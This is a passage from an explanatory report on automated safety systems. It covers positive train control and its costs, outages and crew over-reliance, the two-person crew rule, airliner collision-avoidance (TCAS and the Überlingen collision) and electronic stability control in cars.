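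The FRA asked Congress for power to extend the deadline on particular lines, to certify systems provisionally and to accept other safety technology in place of PTC. The GAO supported the request, but Congress did not act until freight railroads issued a warning in the fall of 2015. They said they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on unequipped lines at the end of the year, because running those trains would break the law. The warning affected many Amtrak and commuter trains because they use freight companies' track.

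On October 29, 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to the end of 2018. A railroad could get up to two more years if it had installed all the hardware and acquired its radio spectrum by then, and if the FRA approved its schedule. Most of the industry needed the extra time. In June 2018, PTC was operating on 66 percent of the required freight mileage but only 2 percent of the passenger network, according to the Congressional Research Service.

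The FRA announced on December 29, 2020, that PTC was working on all 57,536 required route miles. Progressive Railroading's *FRA* (2020) reports the industry's cost figures as nearly $11.5 billion for the largest freight railroads and more than $4 billion for commuter lines. The total, at least $15 billion, is about as much as US railroads invest in a typical year. The federal government provided $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

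In 2009 the FRA estimated the present value of development and equipment costs at $4.8 billion. The two totals differ by more than $10 billion. The forecast was in 2009 dollars and discounted later spending, but those adjustments explain only part of the difference, and the final network was smaller than the one Congress first ordered. Unless PTC prevents more accidents than the FRA expected, or costs less to maintain, its ratio of cost to safety benefit is even worse than the forecast of about 20 to 1.

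### Derailments during the delay

On December 1, 2013, a Metro-North commuter train entered a 30-mile-per-hour curve in the Bronx at 82 miles per hour and derailed, killing four passengers. The line already had automatic train control, but Metro-North's only kept trains apart and did not slow a speeding train when the track ahead was clear. The FRA ordered the railroad to add speed control and to station a second crew member at certain locations until it did.

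On May 12, 2015, an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight passengers. It had entered a curve at 106 miles per hour, where the limit was 50. The NTSB found that radio calls about a nearby train hit by projectiles had distracted the engineer, who probably thought he had already passed the curve, beyond which the limit was 110. It concluded that PTC would have prevented the derailment. According to the Congressional Research Service, Amtrak had used a risk analysis to decide which parts of the route needed its older automatic control, and had left this part out. The case is good evidence for requiring protection along a whole route, since Amtrak had misjudged where engineers might make mistakes. Congress nevertheless extended the PTC deadline five months later.

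On December 18, 2017, an Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, on the first day of passenger service over a rebuilt route, killing three passengers. It had entered a 30-mile-per-hour curve at 78 miles per hour. The regional transit agency that owned the track was still installing PTC. The absence of PTC explains only part of the accident, because the NTSB faulted the agency for failing to protect the curve by other means in the meantime and found that Amtrak had not adequately trained the engineer on the route or the locomotive. Less than two months later, an Amtrak train hit a stationary freight train in South Carolina, on another line where PTC installation was unfinished.

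### What accident data can show

The deaths that PTC is meant to prevent were already rare. According to the GAO, train accidents killed about 10 people a year from 2003 to 2012, excluding trespassing and grade-crossing deaths. PTC could have prevented only some of these deaths. The accident rate had also been falling since 1980, and the safest year on record, 2012, came before railroads had equipped many trains with PTC.

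A few years without a major accident are weak evidence that PTC prevents such accidents. The major accidents in the FRA's 2009 analysis occurred about once every eight years. If they happen at random at that rate, the chance of having none in six years is about 47 percent even without PTC.

Smaller accidents would provide a better test. There were about 52 preventable accidents a year before the mandate, so if the reduction is 80 percent, as the FRA assumed, it should soon be visible in a count of only the four kinds of accident on equipped lines.

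The FRA has cited a rise in accidents of every kind caused by human factors. Relative to traffic, these became more than 40 percent more frequent between 2013 and 2022, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling on train crews. The rate rose 13.6 percent from 2021 to 2022, the first two full years after the railroads finished installing PTC. But this rate is a very poor measure of how well PTC works. It could rise even if PTC worked perfectly, because most train collisions and derailments happen in rail yards, and the Congressional Research Service reported that PTC would probably prevent less than 2 percent of the roughly 2,000 that occur each year.

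Individual cases provide better evidence. By 2020 the NTSB had investigated 154 accidents that it believed PTC could have prevented, Progressive Railroading reported. Amtrak has installed the system at the Philadelphia curve since the 2015 derailment there, and it should slow any train that approaches as fast as that one did. This is a good reason to credit PTC with removing a particular danger, but it is not enough to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the system.

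### When the system fails

Before a train leaves its first terminal, its PTC equipment has to initialize, or start up correctly. In 2023 the equipment failed to initialize on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, or about three trains a day nationwide, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2024). Railroads also voluntarily reported eight system-level outages that year, each affecting several trains.

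A train is generally not allowed to depart if its positive train control system fails to initialize. The FRA allowed such trains to run at reduced speed while the technology was new, but that exception expired at the end of 2022. As a result, a software fault can now strand passengers and stop freight even when the tracks, signals and crews are ready.

If PTC fails after departure, the train may continue at reduced speed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *PTC system use and failures* sets these limits:

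| Signals on the line | Train | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| No block signals | Carrying cargo that is toxic to inhale | 30 mph |
| No block signals | Any other train | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Freight train carrying cargo that is toxic to inhale | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Any other freight train | 49 mph |
| Block signals | Passenger train | 59 mph |
| Cab signals with automatic train control | Any train | 79 mph |

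Someone must report a PTC failure to the railroad as soon as it is safe and practicable. If the fault is on the locomotive, the train may go only as far as the next designated repair point. On lines where crews receive their movement instructions only through PTC, the train must move very slowly until the railroad has cleared all other traffic from the section ahead.

The same restrictions apply when the system is "cut out," or disconnected, during a trip. Crews can therefore override the system, but they must slow down and report it. A 2013 accident in Spain shows the danger of running at full speed without protection. A speeding train derailed, killing 79 people, and investigators found that the operator had turned off the train control system on some locomotives because it was not working properly.

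In October 2024 the FRA proposed to relax its rules in three situations. Empty passenger trains could travel to a workshop for PTC repairs, subject to conditions including a speed limit and a clear track. Railroads could follow a more detailed procedure for switching the system off during maintenance or construction. After an outage that prevented several trains from initializing PTC, trains could run for 24 hours under the speed limits that apply when PTC fails during a trip. They would then have to slow to restricted speed, which is never more than 20 miles per hour. The agency intended this lower limit to push railroads to fix the fault.

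The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the changes would bring net benefits of $81.8 million over ten years, at a 2 percent discount rate. Railroads strongly supported them. Labor unions agreed that trains should be able to keep running safely, but worried that more flexibility would delay repairs or reduce safety. This worry was reasonable, because a ban on departures gives a railroad a strong incentive to keep its equipment working.

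As of July 8, 2026, the 24-hour provision had still not become law, and the Code of Federal Regulations contained only the old, expired exception for trains that fail to initialize. The FRA continues to consider planned outages one at a time. In December 2025, two Florida railroads asked to keep operating while their systems were temporarily off, according to the FRA's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests To Operate*. The agency also dropped a twice-yearly report on PTC performance in July 2025, because a 2021 law already requires railroads to file the same report every quarter.

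### Crews who relied on the speed cap

In September 2026 the FRA warned about accidents that can happen while PTC is working normally. They involve restricted speed, which crews must observe when, for example, they follow another train into an occupied section of track. At restricted speed, a train may not exceed 20 miles per hour and must be able to stop within half the distance the operator can see, which lets two trains approaching each other stop before they meet.

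When a train must run at restricted speed, PTC can enforce only the upper speed limit. Many systems do this in what railroads call Restricted Mode, while the crew remains responsible for stopping in time. In this mode, the system does not detect standing equipment or misaligned switches, and it cannot measure how far the crew can see.

The 20-mile-per-hour cap is not enough for the hypothetical freight train in the earlier example, which needs about 860 feet to stop from that speed even if the brakes take hold at once. If a curve limits the crew's view to 1,000 feet, the train has to be able to stop in half that distance, so it can go no faster than 15 miles per hour. With a view of 500 feet, the limit falls to 11 miles per hour, but the computer would allow 20 in both cases.

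The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) reports that some crews have treated the enforced speed as if it satisfied the whole rule. The agency based this on accident investigations and field observations, and it listed seven recent collisions:

| Date | Speed at collision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 22, 2024 | 12 mph | Freight train hit a helper train; no derailment |
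| March 2, 2024 | 13 mph | Moving train hit a standing train, and a third train hit the derailed cars; 3 locomotives and 9 cars derailed in all |
| December 6, 2024 | 20 mph | 18 freight cars derailed across two trains |
| December 23, 2024 | 30 mph | 4 locomotives and 4 freight cars derailed |
| December 19, 2025 | 17 mph | Passenger equipment derailed; passengers and crew injured |
| January 30, 2026 | 27 mph | Moving train hit a standing train |
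| May 18, 2026 | 13 mph | 6 freight cars derailed |

Five of the seven trains were moving at 20 miles per hour or less when they collided, so a 20-mile-per-hour cap alone would not have prevented those collisions. The other two were going faster than the maximum restricted speed, and reliance on the cap cannot fully explain their accidents.

The findings are preliminary. The Federal Railroad Administration also names distraction, poor visibility and the handling of heavy trains as frequent factors. It does not identify which of the seven crews relied on PTC or compare the number of these collisions with the number before PTC. The advisory is therefore good evidence that over-reliance exists, but it cannot show that PTC has made restricted-speed collisions more common.

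Railroads' own tests may have missed the problem. The FRA found that railroads did too few realistic checks of whether crews could stop within half their range of vision, and warned them against assuming that tests in Restricted Mode covered every operating condition. It recommended more tests of trains following others into occupied track and, where practicable, reviews of onboard video and data recorders. It also asked railroads to train crews on how curves, darkness, wet leaves and a train's weight affect stopping distance. These recommendations are not binding, but the restricted-speed rule is, and engineers or conductors who break it can lose their certification.

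### The two-person crew rule

A rule the FRA issued in April 2024 also requires most trains to carry at least two crew members. Smaller freight railroads can keep one-person operations that are at least two years old, and they can start new ones that don't carry hazardous cargo if they notify the agency and adopt safety measures. The largest freight railroads need special approval to run one-person crews, and they must show that one person would be at least as safe as two.

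A one-person freight operation under these exceptions must have an alerter, a device that sounds alarms and then applies the brakes if the engineer shows no activity for a certain time. The alerter guards against the engineer collapsing or falling asleep, while PTC guards against missed signals. The FRA identified eight safety functions of conductors that PTC does not perform. A second person can, for example, set hand brakes, help open a crossing blocked by a stopped train and tell firefighters what the train is carrying.

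The agency took more than a decade to reach this position. In July 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the resulting explosions and fires killed 47 people. The FRA proposed requiring two-person crews in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2019. It said it had no reliable data that one-person crews were less safe, and argued that a crew rule could hold back automation that would reduce human error. A federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the FRA had also tried to block state crew laws. The agency then proposed the rule again and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favor.

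Railroads sued, and on August 11, 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority accepted four reasons for caution. The first three were that freight trains were getting longer while human-factor accidents were increasing, that research had raised concerns about the demands on a lone engineer, and that PTC was new and still had outages. The fourth was testimony from railroad workers and others. One former engineer described how a child on the track did not react to the horn or bell, so the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved the child away.

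Judge Elizabeth Branch objected in her dissent that the FRA had relied on largely the same evidence it had found insufficient in 2019 and had not identified any accident caused by having one person on board instead of two. Even the Lac-Mégantic derailment was doubtful support, since Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, from the National Taxpayers Union, which supported the railroads in court, makes a similar argument and says that one-person crews have operated safely.

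Branch was right about the statistics, but a court reviewing a federal rule asks whether the agency's reasoning was reasonable, and the majority held that the FRA did not have to wait for enough accidents involving one-person crews. The ruling therefore does not establish that two-person crews are safer than one-person crews. After the Philadelphia derailment, the NTSB had already asked the FRA to collect the missing data by recording how many people were in the controlling cab in each accident, and to use the results to assess crew rules.

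The railroads and the FRA also disagreed about what the rule would cost. The FRA estimated $6.6 million over ten years, but it did not count the wages of second crew members, because the largest railroads already used two people. The railroads replied that without the rule they would have switched to one. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, the majority discounted those predicted costs partly because the FRA might approve some one-person crews. That leaves a gap in the analysis, since the savings from smaller crews are a large part of what the railroads stood to lose.

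President Biden's FRA issued the rule, and the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen thanked the Trump administration for defending it in court. In 2020, FRA administrator Ron Batory had similarly said that PTC did not replace the people who operate trains. Railroads can still try to show that one person is enough on particular lines. Those that win special approval must send the FRA safety data from their one-person crews every year, which could eventually provide the comparison that was missing in court.

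## Airliner collision avoidance: when pilots must obey the machine over the controller

Under international rules, an instruction from the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) takes precedence over a controller's. The pilot usually still flies the aircraft, but the controller loses authority while the instruction lasts, which in Europe is 25 seconds on average.

The rule became explicit internationally only after a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. Pilots still often respond to TCAS instructions too weakly or not at all.

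### How TCAS chooses a maneuver

TCAS works independently of controllers and their radar. It sends radio signals to the transponders of surrounding aircraft, the same devices that reply to air traffic control radar. The replies give each aircraft's distance, its rough direction and usually its altitude. About once a second, TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest. An alert at a fixed distance would leave a pilot less time to avoid a fast jet than a slow propeller plane. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual from the European air traffic organization, traces the time-based method to the American scientist John Morrel, who proposed it in 1956.

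If the aircraft are also close in altitude, or soon will be, the crew first hears "Traffic, traffic," typically 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. After this traffic advisory, pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they must not maneuver. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory such as "Climb, climb" follows, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. Despite its name, pilots must comply with it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

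TCAS compares the paths the aircraft would take if it climbed or descended, and normally picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. It then selects the gentlest maneuver that makes the gap large enough. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. All the instructions are vertical because TCAS measures the other aircraft's bearing too inaccurately to recommend a turn.

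TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off or broken. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and a business jet, both equipped with TCAS, collided head-on over Brazil after the business jet's transponder stopped working without its crew noticing. The business jet landed, but all 154 people on the Boeing died.

### A head-on encounter in numbers

On July 10, 2026, an Iberia Airbus and an Air Europa Boeing 787 were flying toward each other at 36,000 feet near the Canary Islands. After TCAS alerts, the Airbus descended 500 feet and the Boeing climbed 400, according to *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026), from the German aviation site aero.de. Spanish investigators have opened an inquiry.

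An invented encounter of the same kind shows how little time the crews have. Suppose each aircraft is flying at 450 knots, so that they close at 900 knots, or one nautical mile every four seconds. At this altitude the traffic advisory comes 48 seconds before the closest approach, when the aircraft are 12 nautical miles apart. The resolution advisory comes at 35 seconds, when they are 8.75 miles apart. (The real calculation adds a small safety margin to the distance.)

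TCAS is designed for a pilot who takes five seconds to react, then accelerates upward or downward at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, or about 8 feet per second every second. The aircraft reaches a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) in 3.1 seconds, after moving 39 feet. It moves another 672 feet in the remaining 26.9 seconds, for a total of about 710. TCAS is designed to produce a gap of at least 600 feet at this altitude.

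| What the crews do | Vertical gap at closest approach |
|---|---|
| Both follow their instructions | 1,420 feet |
| One follows, the other stays level | 710 feet |
| One follows but reacts five seconds late, the other stays level | 585 feet |
| One follows, the other maneuvers equally hard in the same direction | 0 feet |

These figures are for a case where the first instruction never changes. TCAS can increase the required climb or descent rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction. It can also instruct pilots to level off once the aircraft are far enough apart, which may be why the two aircraft near the Canary Islands moved less than the ones in this example.

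The rules forbid pilots to maneuver against an instruction because doing so can cancel out the other crew's maneuver, as the last row of the table shows. A crew that does nothing still benefits from that maneuver.

### Thirty years from idea to requirement

The airline industry began work on a collision avoidance system in 1955. The project became more urgent the following year, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, but by the early 1960s the technology was clearly not good enough. Later prototypes worked in staged tests, but they would have produced so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped trusting them.

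In the mid-1970s engineers developed a collision avoidance system that used the transponders aircraft already carried for air traffic control. An airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego in 1978, killing 144 people. Three years later the FAA began developing TCAS from the earlier design. Prototypes soon flew on two Boeing 727s in regular service, with displays that only trained observers could see.

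On August 31, 1986, an Aeroméxico DC-9 approaching Los Angeles hit a small Piper aircraft over the suburb of Cerritos. The collision killed all 67 people on the two aircraft and 15 on the ground. The Piper was not in radio contact with any controller, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-214 and Cessna 172/ McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32 and Piper PA-28-181*, and its pilot had entered controlled airspace without permission.

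The NTSB named the limitations of air traffic control, including its lack of an automatic backup, as the probable cause. It listed the Piper's unauthorized entry and the limits of "see and avoid," the principle that pilots watch for other aircraft and steer clear, as contributing factors. This Day in Aviation's *31 August 1986* reproduces the finding.

Aeroméxico had already blamed the government in a filing described in the Los Angeles Times' *Aeromexico Says FAA Failures Led to Disaster*. Its lawyers argued that the FAA had failed to investigate earlier intrusions by private pilots and that the airline's crew could not have avoided the collision. When the NTSB published its findings in July 1987, an Aeroméxico lawyer said they fully vindicated the airline.

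According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cerritos Crash Tied to Traffic Control System*, the NTSB called for anti-collision devices on airliners and stricter enforcement against pilots who enter restricted airspace. It also wanted small planes near some airports to carry altitude-reporting equipment. TCAS cannot calculate whether a pilot should climb or descend unless the other aircraft has that equipment, so private pilots had to change their equipment too. AOPA, their association, wrote in *Landmark Accidents Collision over Cerritos* that few accidents had changed airspace and equipment rules as much.

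In 1987 Congress required TCAS on some categories of US and foreign aircraft flying in American airspace. It made a long-standing proposal compulsory soon after a disaster, as it would again after Chatsworth. But TCAS was much closer to completion than PTC was in 2008, and the first operational version entered service in April 1990. By the early 2000s airliners worldwide had to carry it.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

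On the night of July 1, 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was flying west across southern Germany on its way to Barcelona. A DHL Boeing 757 freighter was flying north from Italy toward Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles, and the same controller in Zurich was handling both.

Less than a minute before the collision, the controller noticed the danger and told the Tupolev crew to descend 1,000 feet. Seconds after they began descending, their TCAS called "climb." At about the same time, the Boeing's TCAS called "descend," and its crew obeyed.

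The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction. According to an appendix to the report by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, one of them said, "It says 'climb'." Another replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller repeated his instruction and told them that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, but the Boeing was coming from the left.

The BFU also reconstructed the last seconds:

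| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 | TCAS calls for the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS calls for the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) records that all 71 people on the two aircraft died. The bureau named two immediate causes. The controller did not notice in time that the aircraft were getting too close, and the Tupolev crew continued to descend after receiving a TCAS instruction to climb. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators criticized everyone involved except the Boeing's pilots.

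But the Tupolev crew were following the practice they knew. The journalist David Learmount reported in Flight International that Russian authorities had confirmed that a controller's command took precedence over TCAS. He also spoke to pilots from two British airlines, a Danish airline and the Royal Air Force who said they would probably have done the same, although they knew their own procedures gave TCAS priority.

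In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The pilots saw each other in time, but 11 people suffered serious injuries. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, describes the circumstances as nearly identical to those at Überlingen and notes that US rules clearly put TCAS first, while the international rules did not address such a conflict.

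### Why the rule puts TCAS first

The BFU argued that TCAS could work only if pilots had a single procedure, which was to follow its instructions. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, it called "clear and unambiguous procedural instructions" an essential prerequisite. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to respond to a resolution advisory at once and never maneuver against it. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) set common equipment requirements and operating procedures for the European Union.

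A rule that always put the controller first might also have prevented the collision, because the danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed the collision avoidance system. When the aircraft met, the Tupolev was 1,110 feet below its original altitude, so it would have passed under the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

There are still good reasons to prefer TCAS. It is meant to prevent a collision after air traffic control has failed, so letting the controller overrule it would bring back the error it is meant to correct. TCAS also has newer information, updating every second, while the European controllers' radar data that EUROCONTROL studied updated every four seconds. It coordinates directly with the other aircraft, but a controller usually does not know what it has instructed until a pilot reports it by radio. The Boeing's crew managed to do so only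 13 seconds before the collision.

The rules restrict the controller as well as the pilot. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must answer "Roger" and must not try to change the aircraft's path. The controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from the others in the encounter. A pilot who receives a conflicting instruction should reply "Unable, TCAS RA." When the system announces "Clear of conflict," the crew returns to the controller's last clearance or asks for a new one.

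American practice gives pilots more discretion, allowing them to decline an instruction if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation." ICAO's procedures make no exception for visual contact, because pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or the one they see may be about to follow its own instruction.

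Engineers also had to change TCAS itself. The older software sometimes failed to reverse its instructions when one crew ignored TCAS and both aircraft climbed or descended together. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) traces the proposed correction to 2004, after European monitoring had exposed the weakness. The new software, version 7.1, also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed" with "Level off, level off." SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* explains that many pilots had responded to the old instruction by climbing or descending faster when they should have been climbing or descending more slowly. Europe did not require version 7.1 on all large civil aircraft until December 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen, and some aircraft in the United States may still use older versions.

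### How often pilots comply

The best recent evidence comes from Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, a EUROCONTROL study of a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 initial instructions that lasted at least eight seconds, and judged the responses by two methods:

| | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
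|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly, strict method | 38 percent | 55 percent |
| Followed correctly, method allowing for reaction time | 55 percent | 54 percent |
| Right direction but too weak, method allowing for reaction time | 31 percent | 28 percent |

The strict method can count a pilot's correct response as a failure. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS calls for a climb. If the pilot reacts in five seconds and then accelerates upward as expected, the aircraft will only just have stopped descending eight seconds after the alert, so the strict method would record a failure. The second method counts this response as correct.

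The choice of method matters even more for the most dangerous mistake, maneuvering in the opposite direction to the instruction. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal to their members after the study came out, the international federations of airline pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) cited its finding that 34 percent of responses were opposite. But that figure comes from the strict method, which Michalski and Drozdowski suspect counts too many opposite responses. By the second method, around 5 percent of responses to climb and descend instructions were opposite.

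No more than 33 percent of responses to climb and descend instructions were correct by either method. More than half of pilots responded incorrectly when TCAS reversed or strengthened an instruction, which is when a prompt response matters most. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites an older study in which 64 percent of pilots complied only partially and 23 percent went the wrong way. The studies used different methods, so they cannot show whether compliance has improved.

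Many of these failures probably did little harm, because almost two-thirds of initial instructions in Europe are to level off, often when the aircraft are still well apart. Michalski and Drozdowski found larger vertical gaps when pilots complied, but too few close encounters to measure the effect on collision risk. Blajev and Drozdowski report in *TCAS RA not followed* that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by an estimated factor of five, and that better compliance would reduce it further.

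The 2022 study did not examine why pilots fail to comply. According to EUROCONTROL's guide, pilots ignore the system's instructions or do the opposite mainly because they misread the display, put the controller first or trust their own view of the other aircraft. Lack of practice may also contribute. In the busiest European airspace an aircraft receives a resolution advisory about once every 7,250 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year might see one in a decade. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* reports that about 5 percent of pilots involved in cases of non-compliance had received no TCAS training in the previous five years.

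Some flights do not have this protection. In a two-week sample, Michalski and Drozdowski found that TCAS was not operating on 1.4 percent of airline flights. On another 0.6 percent it could only give warnings, probably in most cases because the crew had selected the wrong mode. A train whose PTC fails to start generally may not depart, but an airliner may fly with TCAS out of service for up to ten days in most of Europe and up to three in Germany.

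### Autopilots that fly the maneuver

Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot when they receive a resolution advisory and fly the maneuver by hand. Airbus has responded to poor compliance by letting the autopilot fly it. If the autopilot is on when the advisory comes, the aircraft starts the maneuver within five seconds and the pilots monitor it. They can also take over by hand, with guidance on their displays.

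With this function, the autopilot carries out the TCAS instruction without depending on the pilot. The pilot can still override the autopilot but remains legally bound to follow the instruction. The function should remove some of the most common errors, because an autopilot is unlikely to misread "climb" or follow the controller instead. EUROCONTROL says it is designed to perform at least as well as a pilot, but the agency's published compliance figures do not compare aircraft with and without the function.

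All A350s and A380s have the function, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. In September 2021, only about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft were flying with it.

Airbus also tries to prevent unnecessary instructions. TCAS does not take into account that an autopilot is about to level off, so an aircraft climbing quickly toward its assigned altitude can appear to be on a collision course with another 1,000 feet above that altitude. A second Airbus function slows the climb or descent after a traffic advisory, often before a resolution advisory becomes necessary.

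### ACAS X

TCAS follows fixed rules designed for the traffic and aircraft of the 1990s. Engineers have found it hard to change those rules to reduce unnecessary alerts without making the system less safe, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). ACAS Xa, the airliner version of a newer family of systems called ACAS X, instead uses a model of how aircraft are likely to move. It assigns a penalty to each possible action, including giving no alert, with larger penalties for dangerous or needlessly disruptive choices.

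Designers calculate most of the penalty scores for possible actions in advance and store them in a large table. In flight, the computer estimates both aircraft's positions and movements, looks up the scores and picks the action with the lowest penalty. It can also use the satellite navigation positions that other aircraft broadcast, after checking them against transponder replies. The same inputs always produce the same instruction, and pilots must respond as they would to TCAS. People still have to decide how many unnecessary alerts to accept to prevent a collision, and the scores in the table reflect that decision.

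ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* made the new standards applicable from November 2022. A European Commission (2025) regulation that took effect in March 2025 lets airlines use either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1. Other versions of ACAS X are for drones, and one can also instruct an aircraft to turn. As of April 2025, the Airbus function that flies the maneuver automatically was not yet available on aircraft with ACAS Xa.

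### Obeying a false alert

In July 2026, *Anti-collision alarms sound in the cockpits of two Delta planes* (Cooper, 2026) reported a close call at Atlanta's airport. A Delta jet that had abandoned its landing came so close to another Delta jet taking off that alarms sounded in both cockpits. One of the jets had been instructed to turn in front of the other. An automatic system independent of the controller is useful in such cases.

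Many alerts are less urgent. In more than two-thirds of European resolution advisories, the aircraft are still as far apart as air traffic control requires when the instruction comes. TCAS may be working correctly in these cases, since it has no data showing that both pilots intend to level off. False alerts, by contrast, come from bad data. Mechanics who test a transponder on the ground can create a "ghost" aircraft in the sky above, and a faulty TCAS can identify its own aircraft as an intruder. EUROCONTROL believes that jamming or faking satellite navigation signals could also trigger unnecessary instructions in rare cases.

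Pilots cannot reliably tell a false alert from a real one in the seconds available, so they have to follow both. Following an alert can take an aircraft away from the altitude its controller assigned and, rarely, toward a third aircraft, which may then receive its own instruction.

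## Electronic stability control: automatic correction required on every new car

Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels to keep a car pointed where the driver is steering. Unlike TCAS, which needs a pilot or autopilot to fly the maneuver it calls for, ESC makes the correction itself, often before the driver senses a skid. US law has required it on almost all new cars, vans, pickups and SUVs since September 2011, and U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) set a separate standard for heavy vehicles.

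### How the computer detects a skid

A car normally changes direction in proportion to how far the driver turns the steering wheel, but this stops being true near the limit of the tires' grip. The rear wheels may slide outward, making the car turn too much and spin (oversteer), or the front wheels may slide, making it turn too little (understeer). A skilled driver can sometimes stop a spin by briefly steering the other way, but most drivers would not manage this in a panic.

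NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) made ESC compulsory and explains how it works. Sensors measure the car's speed, steering angle, sideways acceleration and yaw rate (how fast the car is rotating as seen from above). When a car follows a curve properly, its yaw rate equals its sideways acceleration divided by its speed. The computer calculates this rate and compares it with the measured yaw rate.

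Suppose a car takes a left-hand curve at 60 miles per hour, or 88 feet per second, with a sideways acceleration of 19.3 feet per second every second (about 0.6 g). These figures are invented. The correct yaw rate is:

19.3 ÷ 88 ≈ 0.22 radians per second, or 12.6 degrees per second

Now the rear tires begin to slide, and the sensor measures 20 degrees per second. At that rate, the car would point more than 7 degrees too far to the left within a second. ESC briefly brakes the right front wheel, and the drag on that side pulls the nose back to the right. The computer also cuts engine power and, if necessary, applies more brakes to slow the car. If the front tires slide instead and the car turns too slowly, ESC brakes the left rear wheel to pull the nose to the left.

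Even an expert driver could not brake a single wheel, because the pedal brakes all four. Steering also loses much of its effect near the limit of grip, while braking one wheel still turns the car.

ESC cannot create grip, so a car going much too fast for a curve will still drift off the road, though it should not spin. It also cannot help a driver who has fallen asleep or is looking elsewhere. ESC determines the driver's intended direction from the steering wheel, so although it can override the accelerator, it does not enforce a destination or speed limit of its own. PTC, by contrast, stops a train even when the engineer intends to keep going.

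### Evidence before the rule

Researchers at the University of Iowa put 120 drivers in a simulator and confronted them with a vehicle backing into their lane, a curve that tightened unexpectedly and a gust of wind. Half drove with ESC on and half with it off. Drivers lost control in 50 of 179 runs without ESC and in 6 of 179 with it, a reduction of 88 percent.

For real crashes, NHTSA compared models that had ESC as standard equipment with earlier versions of the same models. Its preliminary study, in 2004, used police records from five states. Cars without ESC had 1,483 single-vehicle crashes and cars with it had 699, but the two groups had not driven the same distance. The agency therefore used collisions between vehicles as a yardstick, of which the groups had 19,444 and 14,090:

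1 − (699 ÷ 1,483) ÷ (14,090 ÷ 19,444) ≈ 35 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes

The method assumes that ESC has no effect on collisions between vehicles. If it prevents some of those too, the calculation understates its benefit. A larger study used a better yardstick, made up of crashes that ESC could hardly influence, such as those in which the car was parked or another vehicle hit it from behind. The rule relied on a draft of this study, which appeared in final form three months later as Dang's *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (2007). The draft found these reductions:

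| Type of crash | Cars | SUVs |
|---|---|---|
| All single-vehicle crashes | 34 percent | 59 percent |
| Single-vehicle rollovers | 71 percent | 84 percent |
| Fatal single-vehicle crashes | 35 percent | 67 percent |
| Fatal single-vehicle rollovers | 69 percent | 88 percent |
| Collisions between vehicles in which the driver was at fault | 11 percent | 16 percent |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reported in 2004 that ESC reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 56 percent. European and Japanese studies of crash data also found large reductions in single-vehicle crashes, though most used small samples.

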